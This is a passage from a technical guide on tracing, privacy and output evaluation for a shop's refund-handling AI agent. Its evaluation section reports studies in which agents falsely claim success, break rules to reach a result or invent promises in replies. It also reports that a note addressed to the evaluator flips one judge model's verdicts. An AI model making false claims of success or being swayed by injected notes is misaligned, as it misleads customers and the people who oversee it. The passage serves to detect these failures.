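Traces can also go missing. If the destination is unreachable, an Agent SDK agent keeps working and silently drops its telemetry, unless the developer has turned on diagnostics. It sends traces every five seconds and loses any unsent spans if the process is killed. Runs that end in a crash are therefore more likely to have incomplete traces, and a crash just after a payment is one of the likelier causes of a duplicate payment. The shop can detect missing traces by comparing the number of refunds in its payment records with the number of `issue_refund` spans each day. A large gap means that the traces are incomplete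 or that something other than the agent is issuing refunds.

Anthropic's announcement advises customers to review an agent's traces and widen its access as it proves reliable. That is reasonable for a coding agent whose traces include its test results. For the refund agent, a thousand traces without errors would be weak grounds for raising its refund limit unless somebody had also checked the payments and the refusals.

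### What the standard fields leave out

A specification sets common names for the fields in a trace, so a shop can compare its refund agent with its shipping agent, or this month's runs with last month's. The shop can only learn whether those fields are enough to explain a failure by checking them against actual failures. The refund agent's four silent failures give a rough idea of whether they are.

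The overspending run is easy to diagnose because the number of model calls, the token counts and the repeated tool names show that the run was expensive and where the tokens went. A double payment is visible if the agent called the tool twice, or if the trace includes the tool server's spans. The wrong policy is harder to detect because the data source field identifies the store that the agent searched, and last year's rules may be in the same store as this year's. OpenTelemetry has an optional field for the documents that a search returned, which would show the policy edition if the shop gives each edition a separate identifier. A wrongful refusal looks the same as a rightful one unless the trace includes the delivery date and the rule, which the standard fields can record only in the optional text.

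For the refund agent, the shop would need to add at least the following:

- The order number. A customer can ask for the same refund in two separate conversations and receive it twice. Each trace is correct taken alone, and the conversation identifiers differ, so only the order number links them.
- The payment reference, which shows whether money moved and how many times.
- The edition of the policy, the prompt and the tools. The conventions offer one agent version, a free-form label that the shop supplies, and it won't change when somebody edits the policy page unless the shop makes it change.
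- The customer's account, preferably under a pseudonym. In the Agent SDK, the identity on each event belongs to the credential that the shop uses to call Anthropic, so every customer looks the same until the shop adds its own field.
- Any human approval, and the time spent waiting for it. The Agent SDK has a separate span for this wait, but OpenTelemetry's list of standard operations has none.
- The result of each guardrail check, which the list of operations also lacks. UiPath's *Agents release notes* (2026) describe a trace export, in public preview since February, that includes them.
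- Whether the task succeeded. An evaluation event can carry this, once the shop has defined success and built something that measures it.

The shop will have to choose its own names for most of these fields, so they won't be comparable with anyone else's. That matters little, because the people who need to explain a bad refund work at the shop. The order number, payment reference and customer account need more care, because anyone who can open the trace can use them to look up the customer.

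## Explaining answers without exposing private data: leaks, redaction tests and law

Someone reading the trace can identify a customer from an order number or an account field, but the conversation usually reveals more. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 34 and writes that she spent two weeks in hospital. The shop's policy makes an exception for illness, but the agent refuses because the 30-day refund window has closed. An engineer can't tell from durations and statuses why this refusal was wrong. The engineer needs to read the customer's sentence about her health, which most of the shop's staff have no reason to see.

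*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the step at which a group of agents went wrong, runs into the same conflict. It describes each step's inputs and outputs as essential for locating a fault but warns that they may contain private information. The benchmark avoids most of the problem by using public tasks instead of real users, and people inspected every trace before release. A shop with 1,000 real conversations a day can't replace its users with public tasks or have people inspect every trace. Many agents handle such data, with 69% of those in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieving confidential data.

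### Where private data enters a trace

Private data reaches the refund agent's trace from more places than the chat box:

- Customers' messages. People paste in card numbers and explain their illnesses.
- Retrieved documents. The refund policy is public, but a search of old support tickets can return another customer's complaint.
- Tool arguments and results. The agent needs only a delivery date from the order lookup, which may also return a name, an address and a phone number.
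- Error messages. A payment library may quote the whole rejected request in its error text. This text often reaches the logs by its own route, so turning off content capture doesn't necessarily remove it.
- Judge explanations. An automated judge that fails the reply above may explain that the agent ignored the customer's hospital stay.

The agent loop also creates more copies, because the prompt for every model call includes the conversation so far. In a refund run with four model calls, the customer's first message appears in all four prompts and the result of the order lookup appears in three. The shop has to find every copy of an address to delete it.

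### Three exposures

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could query without a password. The Chinese AI company's database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal services. One column held span names, so these logs were ordinary telemetry that included users' conversations. The researchers found the database within minutes by checking DeepSeek's public web addresses for open ports, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it.

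In mid-2025, independent researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a site where a chatbot screens applicants for jobs at McDonald's. They logged in to a test account using "123456" as both username and password. The site identified each applicant by a number, and changing that number in a request brought up another person's chat and contact details. The numbers went up to about 64 million, so at most that many records were accessible. The researchers opened only a handful.

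Wiz reported another case in February 2026, at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The site's page code contained a database key, which is normal for that type of database, but nobody had set the rules that limit what the key can read. Anyone with the key could read about 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Some of those messages contained working credentials for other services, so a leaked agent log can also give access to other systems.

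All three cases are public because researchers looked for exposed data and published what they found. The cases don't include exposures that only thieves noticed or employees who read conversations out of curiosity, so they can't show how common either problem is. They do show that ordinary mistakes are enough to expose private data. Keeping chats out of the general logs would have made DeepSeek's open database far less damaging, but a separate chat store would also have needed a password.

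### Three ways to handle the text

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the text of prompts, replies and instructions. By default, tracing libraries record none of it. A team can instead record the text on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volume is manageable and the telemetry store meets applicable privacy rules, as in testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data or high volume, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span.

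Separate storage suits production because the shop can let fewer people read the text than the trace. Everyone who can open the trace can read any text stored on the span. But the shop needs some record of the text to investigate the hospital case. If the trace holds only a reference to the text, the shop can also delete the text after a few months and keep the trace for longer.

The usual mechanism for separate storage is an upload hook, a function that runs inside the agent's program:

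1. A model call finishes.
2. The tracing library passes the instructions, the prompt, the reply and the span to the hook.
3. The hook can alter the text, for example by removing card numbers. It then uploads the text to the restricted store and writes the reference on the span.
4. The library sends the span to ordinary telemetry storage without the text.

OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation*, the guide to its Python library for tracing calls to OpenAI models, describes two settings that turn this on, one to select the upload hook and one to name the destination. The references then appear in fields such as `gen_ai.input.messages.ref`. A third setting, independent of the hook, puts prompts, replies, tool arguments and return values directly into the telemetry. If an engineer turns it on for an afternoon of debugging, every conversation from that afternoon goes into the widely readable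 trace, so the shop should check this setting at every release.

The hook should also run whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. If the shop kept 5% of its traces, it would still store the text of all 1,000 daily conversations, and 950 of them would have no trace pointing to them. The restricted store therefore needs its own deletion date. The reference should give only a location, and the store should check who is asking. Otherwise, anyone who can read the trace could also read the conversation.

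### Pseudonyms and the trouble with plain hashes

The shop still has to compare order numbers across runs to catch a refund paid twice in separate conversations. It can do this without displaying the order numbers if it replaces each one with a pseudonym, a stand-in that stays the same wherever that number appears.

People often make pseudonyms with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fixed-length string. Nobody can feasibly calculate the input from the hash, but someone can hash guesses until one matches. To identify order 4417 from its hash, they can hash 1, 2, 3 and so on. An ordinary laptop can compute a million hashes per second, so it can try ten million order numbers in ten seconds. Email addresses have too many possible spellings to try them all, but a guesser can start from a list of real addresses, such as the shop's mailing list or an old data breach.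 At that rate, trying a hundred million addresses would take under two minutes.

OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* warns that hashes can be reversed in practice when the possible inputs are few and predictable, as with numeric user IDs. The same guide gives a configuration that hashes email addresses. A shop could easily copy it without realizing that someone with a mailing list could hash those addresses and look for matches. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing tool that records SHA-256 hashes of messages and, optionally, of prompts and tool arguments. These hashes work well for matching long messages between test runs, but would hide very little for a refund tool whose only argument is an order number. The tool also records short previews of the text, which in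 a support chat may well include the customer's name.

A keyed hash prevents the guessing attack. The shop generates a long random key *k* and records HMAC(*k*, 4417), where HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. Equal order numbers still produce equal pseudonyms, but someone without *k* can't test a guess. The key has to stay out of the telemetry system, because anyone who has both the key and the pseudonyms can test guesses again. A tool that hashes any value an engineer types in would also allow guessing, since the engineer could try order numbers one after another.

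The shop also has to decide whether a pseudonym should stay the same across runs. Adding the run's identifier to the input, as in HMAC(*k*, run, 4417), gives the order a new pseudonym in every run. Readers can then follow the order through one trace but can't build up a customer's history. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how useful traces remain after an export removes private data, found that pseudonyms limited to one run preserved three repairs that an independent program otherwise lost. Three repairs are limited evidence, but the result makes sense because identifying many faults requires checking whether the value in one step equals the value in another. However, run-only pseudonyms would hide that the same refund was paid in two conversations. The refund agent should therefore use shop-wide pseudonyms for order numbers and payment references, and run-only ones for names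 and addresses.

OpenTelemetry also suggests truncation, which keeps only part of a value, such as the domain of an email address or the month of a date. Truncating delivery dates to the month is a poor choice here, because nobody could then check a thirty-day limit.

### How much redaction misses

Pseudonyms work for fields whose contents the shop knows in advance. Removing personal data from free text requires a detector to find it first, and recent tests suggest that detectors miss a lot of it.

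Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive tier, which includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, the miss rates were:

| Detector | Type | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | fixed patterns plus a small language-processing model | 93% |
| GLiNER | small trained model | 58% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | small trained model | 43% |
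| GPT-4.1 | general language model | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general language model | 23% |

These rates only approximate the share of private data that would stay readable after redaction. A detector had to find the passage and name its type correctly, so a date of birth labelled as an ordinary date counted as a miss, although redaction would still have removed it. But catching half of a passage counted as finding it, even though the rest would stay readable. The records are also synthetic and packed with personal data, about 24 items each. Presidio's figure probably reflects the narrow set of categories and languages it covered as much as poor detection.

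The results depend heavily on the text. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio found most of the personal data in tutoring messages, but it also removed many harmless numbers because it misclassified mathematics as identifiers. Language models found about as much personal data with far fewer false detections, especially when prompts explained the mathematical context. Refund conversations also contain many numbers, and deleting "30 days" and "$60" from them protects no one's privacy and makes the agent's decision impossible to check.

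*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) has the test closest to a working agent. It compared a detector based on GPT-4o with human labels on 2,250 messages that agents wrote for users. The detector raised three false alarms but missed 61 disclosures, about 16% of the total. A smaller open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, missed about 4% and raised roughly 40 false alarms, judging from its precision. For a restricted log, 40 unnecessary deletions are much better than 45 more missed disclosures. The shop could also run an open model on its own computers, so it wouldn't have to send possibly private text to another company to be checked.

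Miss rates from different tests are hard to compare, partly because the people who label the data disagree about what counts as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two public benchmarks using written definitions for 12 kinds of identifier. In five categories of one benchmark, 59% to 86% of the positive examples were labelled only in the original version. One was the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", labelled as a passport number although it doesn't mention a passport. Two language models reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so the original labels weren't always wrong. To limit false alarms, Hsu and Berlin also set each detector's threshold on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, which resemble live traffic more closely than a benchmark full of identifiers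 does. Their own small detector found the most identifiers in 11 of 14 comparisons under their labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. But its 12 categories exclude names, addresses and health, so it would miss the hospital stay.

The shop should therefore run its own test. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) uses customer-service conversations in which personal values are already labelled, and counts how many survive anonymisation. The shop could do the same by putting invented names, addresses and card numbers into a few hundred realistic conversations. Such a test won't find kinds of data that nobody thought to plant, so people should also read a sample of redacted text.

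A low miss rate can still leave many private details exposed. If 100 customers a day mention a detail such as an illness and the detector misses 23% of these mentions, a 90-day store contains about 2,070 unredacted mentions. Redacted conversations should therefore stay in the restricted store. Redaction is still worth doing because it reduces the harm if that store leaks.

Redaction may also make diagnosis only slightly harder. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) replaced names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders in conversations between agents, and a tracing method could still identify which agent wrote each passage almost as well as before. But authorship rarely depends on a customer's name. If every order number becomes the same placeholder, a reader can no longer tell whether the agent looked up one order and refunded another. Numbered placeholders, or pseudonyms that stay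 the same only within a single run, would keep that information.

### A two-tier record for the refund agent

The refund agent's record can combine these methods. Every engineer can read the trace, and a few trained reviewers can read the restricted store.

| Part of the run | In the trace | In the restricted store |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages | length, language, reference | text with card numbers removed |
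| Prompts and replies | model, token counts, finish reason, reference | text with card numbers removed |
| Order number and account | shop-wide pseudonyms | real values |
| Delivery | days since delivery | date, name, address |
| Policy | edition, passage, time limit | nothing, since the policy is public |
| Decision | refunded or refused, rule applied, any exception claimed | the agent's explanation |
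| Payment | amount, status, pseudonym of the payment reference | payment reference |
| Errors | category from a fixed list | full error message |
| Judge's verdict | measure, score, label | written explanation |
| Human approval | approver's role, waiting time | approver's name and notes |

The most useful entry is probably the number of days since delivery. The order tool can calculate it from the delivery date and record only the result on the span. A wrongful refusal then appears as "10 days, limit 30, refused", which shows the error without identifying anyone. A simple alert can catch every such case.

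The hospital case is harder because "34 days, limit 30, refused" looks correct. An automated judge can read the conversation inside the restricted store and write only "exception claimed: illness" on the trace, or "exception claimed: yes" to disclose less. A reviewer can then open only the flagged refusals. If the judge misses the exception, only a complaint or a random sample will reveal the mistake.

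Reviewers should open one conversation at a time by its reference, and give a reason. Searching all conversations for a word should need separate permission, since a search is the easiest way to look up a neighbour or a celebrity. The store should record who opened what, when and why, in a log that the reviewers can't edit. Someone also has to read that log, because it won't deter curious employees once they learn that nobody checks it.

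The shop could reasonably keep the text for 90 days, long enough for a refused customer to complain after three weeks and for the shop to investigate. It could keep the trace for a year to compare one holiday season with the next. When a customer complains, the shop can copy that one conversation into the complaint file and keep it until the case closes. The shop needs to delete backups and exported test sets on the same schedule, because otherwise a copy on an engineer's laptop could outlast the 90-day limit.

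Engineers need a faster way to get access during incidents. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its engineers' debugging during a 2025 incident, and if a company provides no emergency access, its engineers will turn on full content capture instead. An on-call engineer could get two hours of access to the affected runs after typing a reason. The system should immediately alert the person responsible for customer data and end the access automatically. On the next working day, someone else should review what the engineer opened. If engineers use emergency access every week, the trace probably lacks a field they need.

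### Analysis that shows staff only aggregates

Some questions concern thousands of conversations, such as why customers are contacting the shop more often this month. Staff can answer them without opening any conversation if software does the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential method in *Clio* (2024):

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details.
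2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model names and describes each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups with too few people in them, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Analysts see only the groups, their descriptions and their sizes.

On synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Its privacy depends on models following instructions at several stages, however, and gives no mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google added one in *Urania* (2025), using differential privacy. Take two collections of conversations, *D* and *D′*, that differ in only one conversation. The method *M* has to satisfy, for every set of possible results *S*:

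Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, the results are almost equally likely with or without any one person's conversation, so they reveal very little about that person. The method adds random noise to achieve this, which also obscures small groups. Usage research has also moved toward greater privacy. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers to label messages so that no researcher had to read them.

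For the refund agent, this kind of analysis could show that 300 customers in a month disputed how the agent counted the thirty days. It is much worse at finding rare failures. With a minimum group size of 50 customers, a fault that affects 15 people a month would stay hidden for more than three months, and even then analysts couldn't see which runs to investigate. The shop can use aggregates to decide where to look, but it still needs the restricted text to explain an individual bad answer.

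### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and that duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, sets the start at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 for the Annex III uses, so many older compliance guides give the wrong date. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Systems already in use on the starting date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

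The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, since Annex III doesn't cover ordinary customer service. If the same shop used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would be high-risk. From December 2027, a new system of that kind would have to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the product goes on sale, and let the company using the system monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum fields, such as the time of each use and who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. It does not require every system to store full conversations.

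Exactly what a log must contain is therefore open to argument. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For the hiring agent, the log should at least show who reviewed a rejection and whether they changed it.

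According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have a matching duty. They must also explain to customers how to collect and interpret the logs, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

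If the shop reused the refund agent's design for hiring, the 90-day limit would conflict with the six-month minimum. Read literally, the duty covers whatever the system logs automatically, so the shop would have to keep applicants' full conversations for at least six months if they are part of the log. A shop that wants to delete them sooner should decide before launch which text the log needs, and get legal advice on the rest.

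Data-protection law applies to both agents. A clause in the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected. The GDPR requires a company to have a stated purpose for personal data, collect no more than that purpose needs and keep the data no longer than necessary, though it sets no fixed number of days. Health data, such as the hospital stay, gets stricter protection. A company can defend a 90-day retention period based on how long complaints take much more easily than keeping every conversation for years in case it needs them someday.

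The GDPR also covers the trace that every engineer can read. A keyed hash of an account number is still personal data for a shop that holds the key, because the shop can link the hash back to the customer. When a customer asks for deletion, the shop can recompute the hash, find the customer's runs, follow their references into the restricted store, and delete whatever it has no legal reason to keep.

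## Output quality: experiments with automated judges and real outcomes

With payment records and a restricted store of conversations, the shop can work out whether a run went well. It should write down the test for a good run in advance, because a polite reply makes it easy to excuse a bad one. For the refund agent, a run is a successful outcome if all of the following are true:

- The decision follows the policy, including its exceptions.
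- The payment records show the amount the shop owed, paid once, or no payment if the shop owed nothing.
- The reply makes no claim that the records contradict.

A handover to staff counts as a success only if the policy calls for one. If nobody can tell yet whether the outcome was a success, the shop should record it as unknown.

### Three kinds of evidence

| Signal | When it arrives | Which runs it covers | How it misleads |
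|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the world (did the right sum go out?) | seconds to a day | every run whose right result software can calculate | misses exceptions and forbidden shortcuts, and fails good runs that the rule didn't foresee |
| People's reactions (thumbs down, reopened ticket, handover) | minutes to weeks | the few where somebody reacts | customers dislike correct refusals and keep quiet about overpayments |
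| Automated judge's grade | seconds to minutes | any run with stored text | rewards replies that sound right |

In the kettle case, a check against real outcomes reads the delivery date, the price and the payment records, and confirms that the shop owed $60 and paid it once. Nothing the agent writes can change the result. The check catches a double payment and a refusal based on a miscounted date. It misses that the customer's hospital stay entitled her to an exception, because the illness appears only in her message. It also passes runs that reached the right result by breaking a rule, which Cao and colleagues found to be common.

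Fixed checks can be too strict as well. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by agents that operate websites. The tasks' own rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A rule may accept only one product listing when another would do just as well. The shop's check would be too strict in the same way if it failed a run for lacking a $60 payment when the customer had chosen a replacement kettle instead.

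People's reactions are harder to interpret. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests, rightly refusing 100, wrongly refusing 20 and overpaying 15. If 20% of the rightly refused customers, 30% of the wrongly refused customers and none of the overpaid customers click thumbs down, the shop gets 26 complaints, and only six of them concern mistakes. Reopening a ticket takes more effort than clicking, so it is better evidence of a real problem, but it may happen weeks later. The handover rate can fall because the agent solves more cases or because it closes cases that staff should have seen.

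Customers also give feedback in their next message, for example by restating a delivery date that the agent got wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied such follow-ups in two collections of real chats and got mixed results when using them to improve a model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the grading partly explains the mixed results. It compared answers that a model had revised with and without the user's feedback, partly on synthetic data with known right answers. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problem more often, but when a fix depended on the feedback, judges often preferred the answer that still had the problem. A high grade from a judge is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a specific complaint.

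### How often judges agree with experts

About half of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey relied on automated judges, and recent studies report high agreement between judges and people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual grading criteria across 100 runs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge grading notes for each task and found kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. However, it counted every case annotators called ambiguous as agreement, which raises the score.

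A judge can agree with experts on most runs and still miss many failures. If 83% of runs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 83% of the time. A judge that passes 98% of good runs and fails 60% of bad ones agrees with them about 91.5% of the time, even though it passes 40% of the bad runs. A team should therefore report both the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good runs it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad runs it fails.

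Judging whole runs is harder than judging single criteria. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and experts rated about 30% of the runs that the best judge marked successful as failures. Two experts agreed with each other on 89.3% of a subset. The judges used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested current models on the same benchmark with a different measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.93, and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 0.87. Fourteen "decision models", which return a probability without writing text, scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

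Advani's results on customer support were far worse. Five judges under five different prompts had to distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. None scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished the task. These models were older than Subramanian's, but the task was also harder because it excluded failures that the agent admitted. The shop needs to catch false claims that a refund is on its way, and the 0.93 for web agents is weak evidence that a judge would catch them.

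### Grading the reply or the whole trace

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is an experiment on a simulated support desk that closely resembles the refund agent's. It started with scripted runs that were correct by construction and planted one fault at a time. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, without needing human labels. Four of the kinds, such as paying the wrong amount or skipping the eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged.

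A small open model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the kind. But it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because their requests and replies were identical, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

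The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. Another 50 runs each had an invented promise in the reply, and the judge caught nine. It passed a reply ending "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the trace mentioned a subscription. Eight of the nine replies it caught contained the same sentence about a voucher, so it could barely detect invented promises in general.

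The step-by-step judge also did better on planted faults than on real ones. Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found problems in 13, all of which had stopped too early. The step-by-step judge flagged six of those 13, along with four of the 47 episodes that the checker had passed. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47.

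For the refund agent, it makes sense to use one judge call to compare the steps with the procedure and another to compare each claim in the reply with the records. Mohammadi didn't test a separate reply check, so the shop would have to measure how well it works. Deciding whether a cited policy passage supports a sentence is another task with its own error rates.

A judge has to do more when runs are longer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers computer-use agents whose runs can last hundreds of steps, and has the judge identify the subgoal each step serves and whether the step makes progress. Checking the final state can't show where such a run went wrong. In Subramanian's tests on long inputs, even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points, so a cheap judge that does well on short refund chats may do badly on long ones.

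### Biases and the choice of judge model

Subramanian also measured several known biases, mostly by asking judges to choose the better of two answers:

- Order. Swapping the two answers changed 29% of Haiku 5.5's verdicts but only 1.4% of those from GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned on. A shop that compares replies from two prompts should run each comparison in both orders.
- Length. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11 points lower than when the better answer was. The decision models lost 13 to 33 points.
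- Authority. Adding a book citation to the worse answer changed 31% of Opus 5.5's verdicts. This is a concern for an agent that cites a policy in every reply, including policies that no longer apply.
- Instructions to the judge. A note addressed to the evaluator, added to the wrong answer, overturned 0.4% of Opus 5.5's correct verdicts and 49% of those from one decision model, Mercury-Decide. A customer could type such a note into the refund chat.

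Mercury-Decide was among the more accurate decision models, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed this weakness. The shop should plant a few such notes in test conversations before it adopts a judge.

The effect of changing the judge depends on what the judge has to decide. *iPrefBench* regraded its runs with a second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the two judges agreed on 99.1% of the items about whether the agent had asked for a piece of required information. These narrow questions leave little to interpretation. In Mohammadi's experiment, where the task was broader, a smaller model caught 99% of the faults but was useless as a judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

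Updating the software that runs the judge's model can also change the judge's results. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model and a newer version of that software. The judge's flags on clean runs fell from 33 to 23, and its flag rate on faults that left the reply unchanged fell to between 20% and 26%. On a dashboard, it would have looked as if the agent had improved. Before changing anything about a judge, the shop should run the old and new versions on the same human-labelled conversations and compare their sensitivity and specificity.

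The shop can also use a cheap judge and send only the cases it is unsure about to a better one. In one of Subramanian's tests, a cheap model that passed its least confident 17% of cases to Opus 5.5 was as accurate as using Opus for every case. On a harder test of correctness, it passed on 41% of cases and was still about three points less accurate than Opus. This can't help when the cheap judge is confidently wrong, as Advani's judges often were.

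### When a judge's findings go nowhere

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's deployed agent, which takes food and drink orders by chat. People read the transcripts and compared their findings with the output of the agent's built-in quality gate. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, which covered 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

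In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge left a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms an order. But the judge could score only understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. These scores could not trigger the gate anyway, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

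Zhang and colleagues didn't check how many of the notes were correct, and the conversations came from a test generator that overproduced difficult cases. The numbers won't apply to other agents, but the same wiring mistake could easily occur in them. The refund agent's judge needs separate categories for wrong decisions, wrong amounts and false claims, and a failure in any of them should go to a person or trigger an alert.

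### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the shop knows how often its judge is wrong, it can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's grades. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. Let *θ* be the true share of good runs and *p* the share that the judge passes. The judge passes most of the good runs and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

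*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 88% of the refund agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. Then *θ* = (0.88 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.58, or about 83%. For 1,000 runs, the counts are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
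|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 811 | 17 | 828 |
| Bad runs | 69 | 103 | 172 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The agent fails 172 customers, 43% more than the 120 calculated from the judge's raw score. The raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below about 95% and too low when it is above that. For example, if every run were good, this judge would still fail 2% of them.

The correction improves the estimate of the rate but does not identify the 69 bad runs that the judge passed, so the shop needs other methods to find the affected customers.

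### How many human labels it takes

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from runs that both people and the judge have graded, and a small sample makes the estimates uncertain. Suppose people label another 200 randomly chosen runs and find 165 good and 35 bad. The judge passed 162 of the good runs (98% sensitivity) and failed 21 of the bad ones (60% specificity). With only 35 bad runs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 74%.

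Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from both samples. If *n* is the number of runs that only the judge graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad runs that people labelled, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With Lee and colleagues' small adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval here is about 75% to 89%. The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 82.5%, with an interval of about 77% to 87%, so adding the 1,000 automated grades made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark.

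A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same data. It starts from the human result and adjusts it only if the judge's grades suggest that the labelled sample was unusual:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on all other runs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

PPI++ chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, so *λ* is near zero when the judge is poor. In the refund example, *λ* is about 0.65 and the margin of error is about four points, compared with five for human labels alone and seven for the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than that correction. But PPI++ needs labels from the same kind of traffic as the runs being evaluated. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels when the share of good runs changes, as long as the judge's error rates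 stay the same.

Those error rates often change when the agent does. Suppose a new prompt makes the refund agent's replies more confident without improving its decisions, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The judge now passes 91% of runs. If the shop corrects that figure using the old specificity, it gets 89%, which looks like a six-point improvement, but the true rate is still 83%.

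*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an extreme case with real data. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. One judge's raw grades put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put it ahead, but by 14.9 points.

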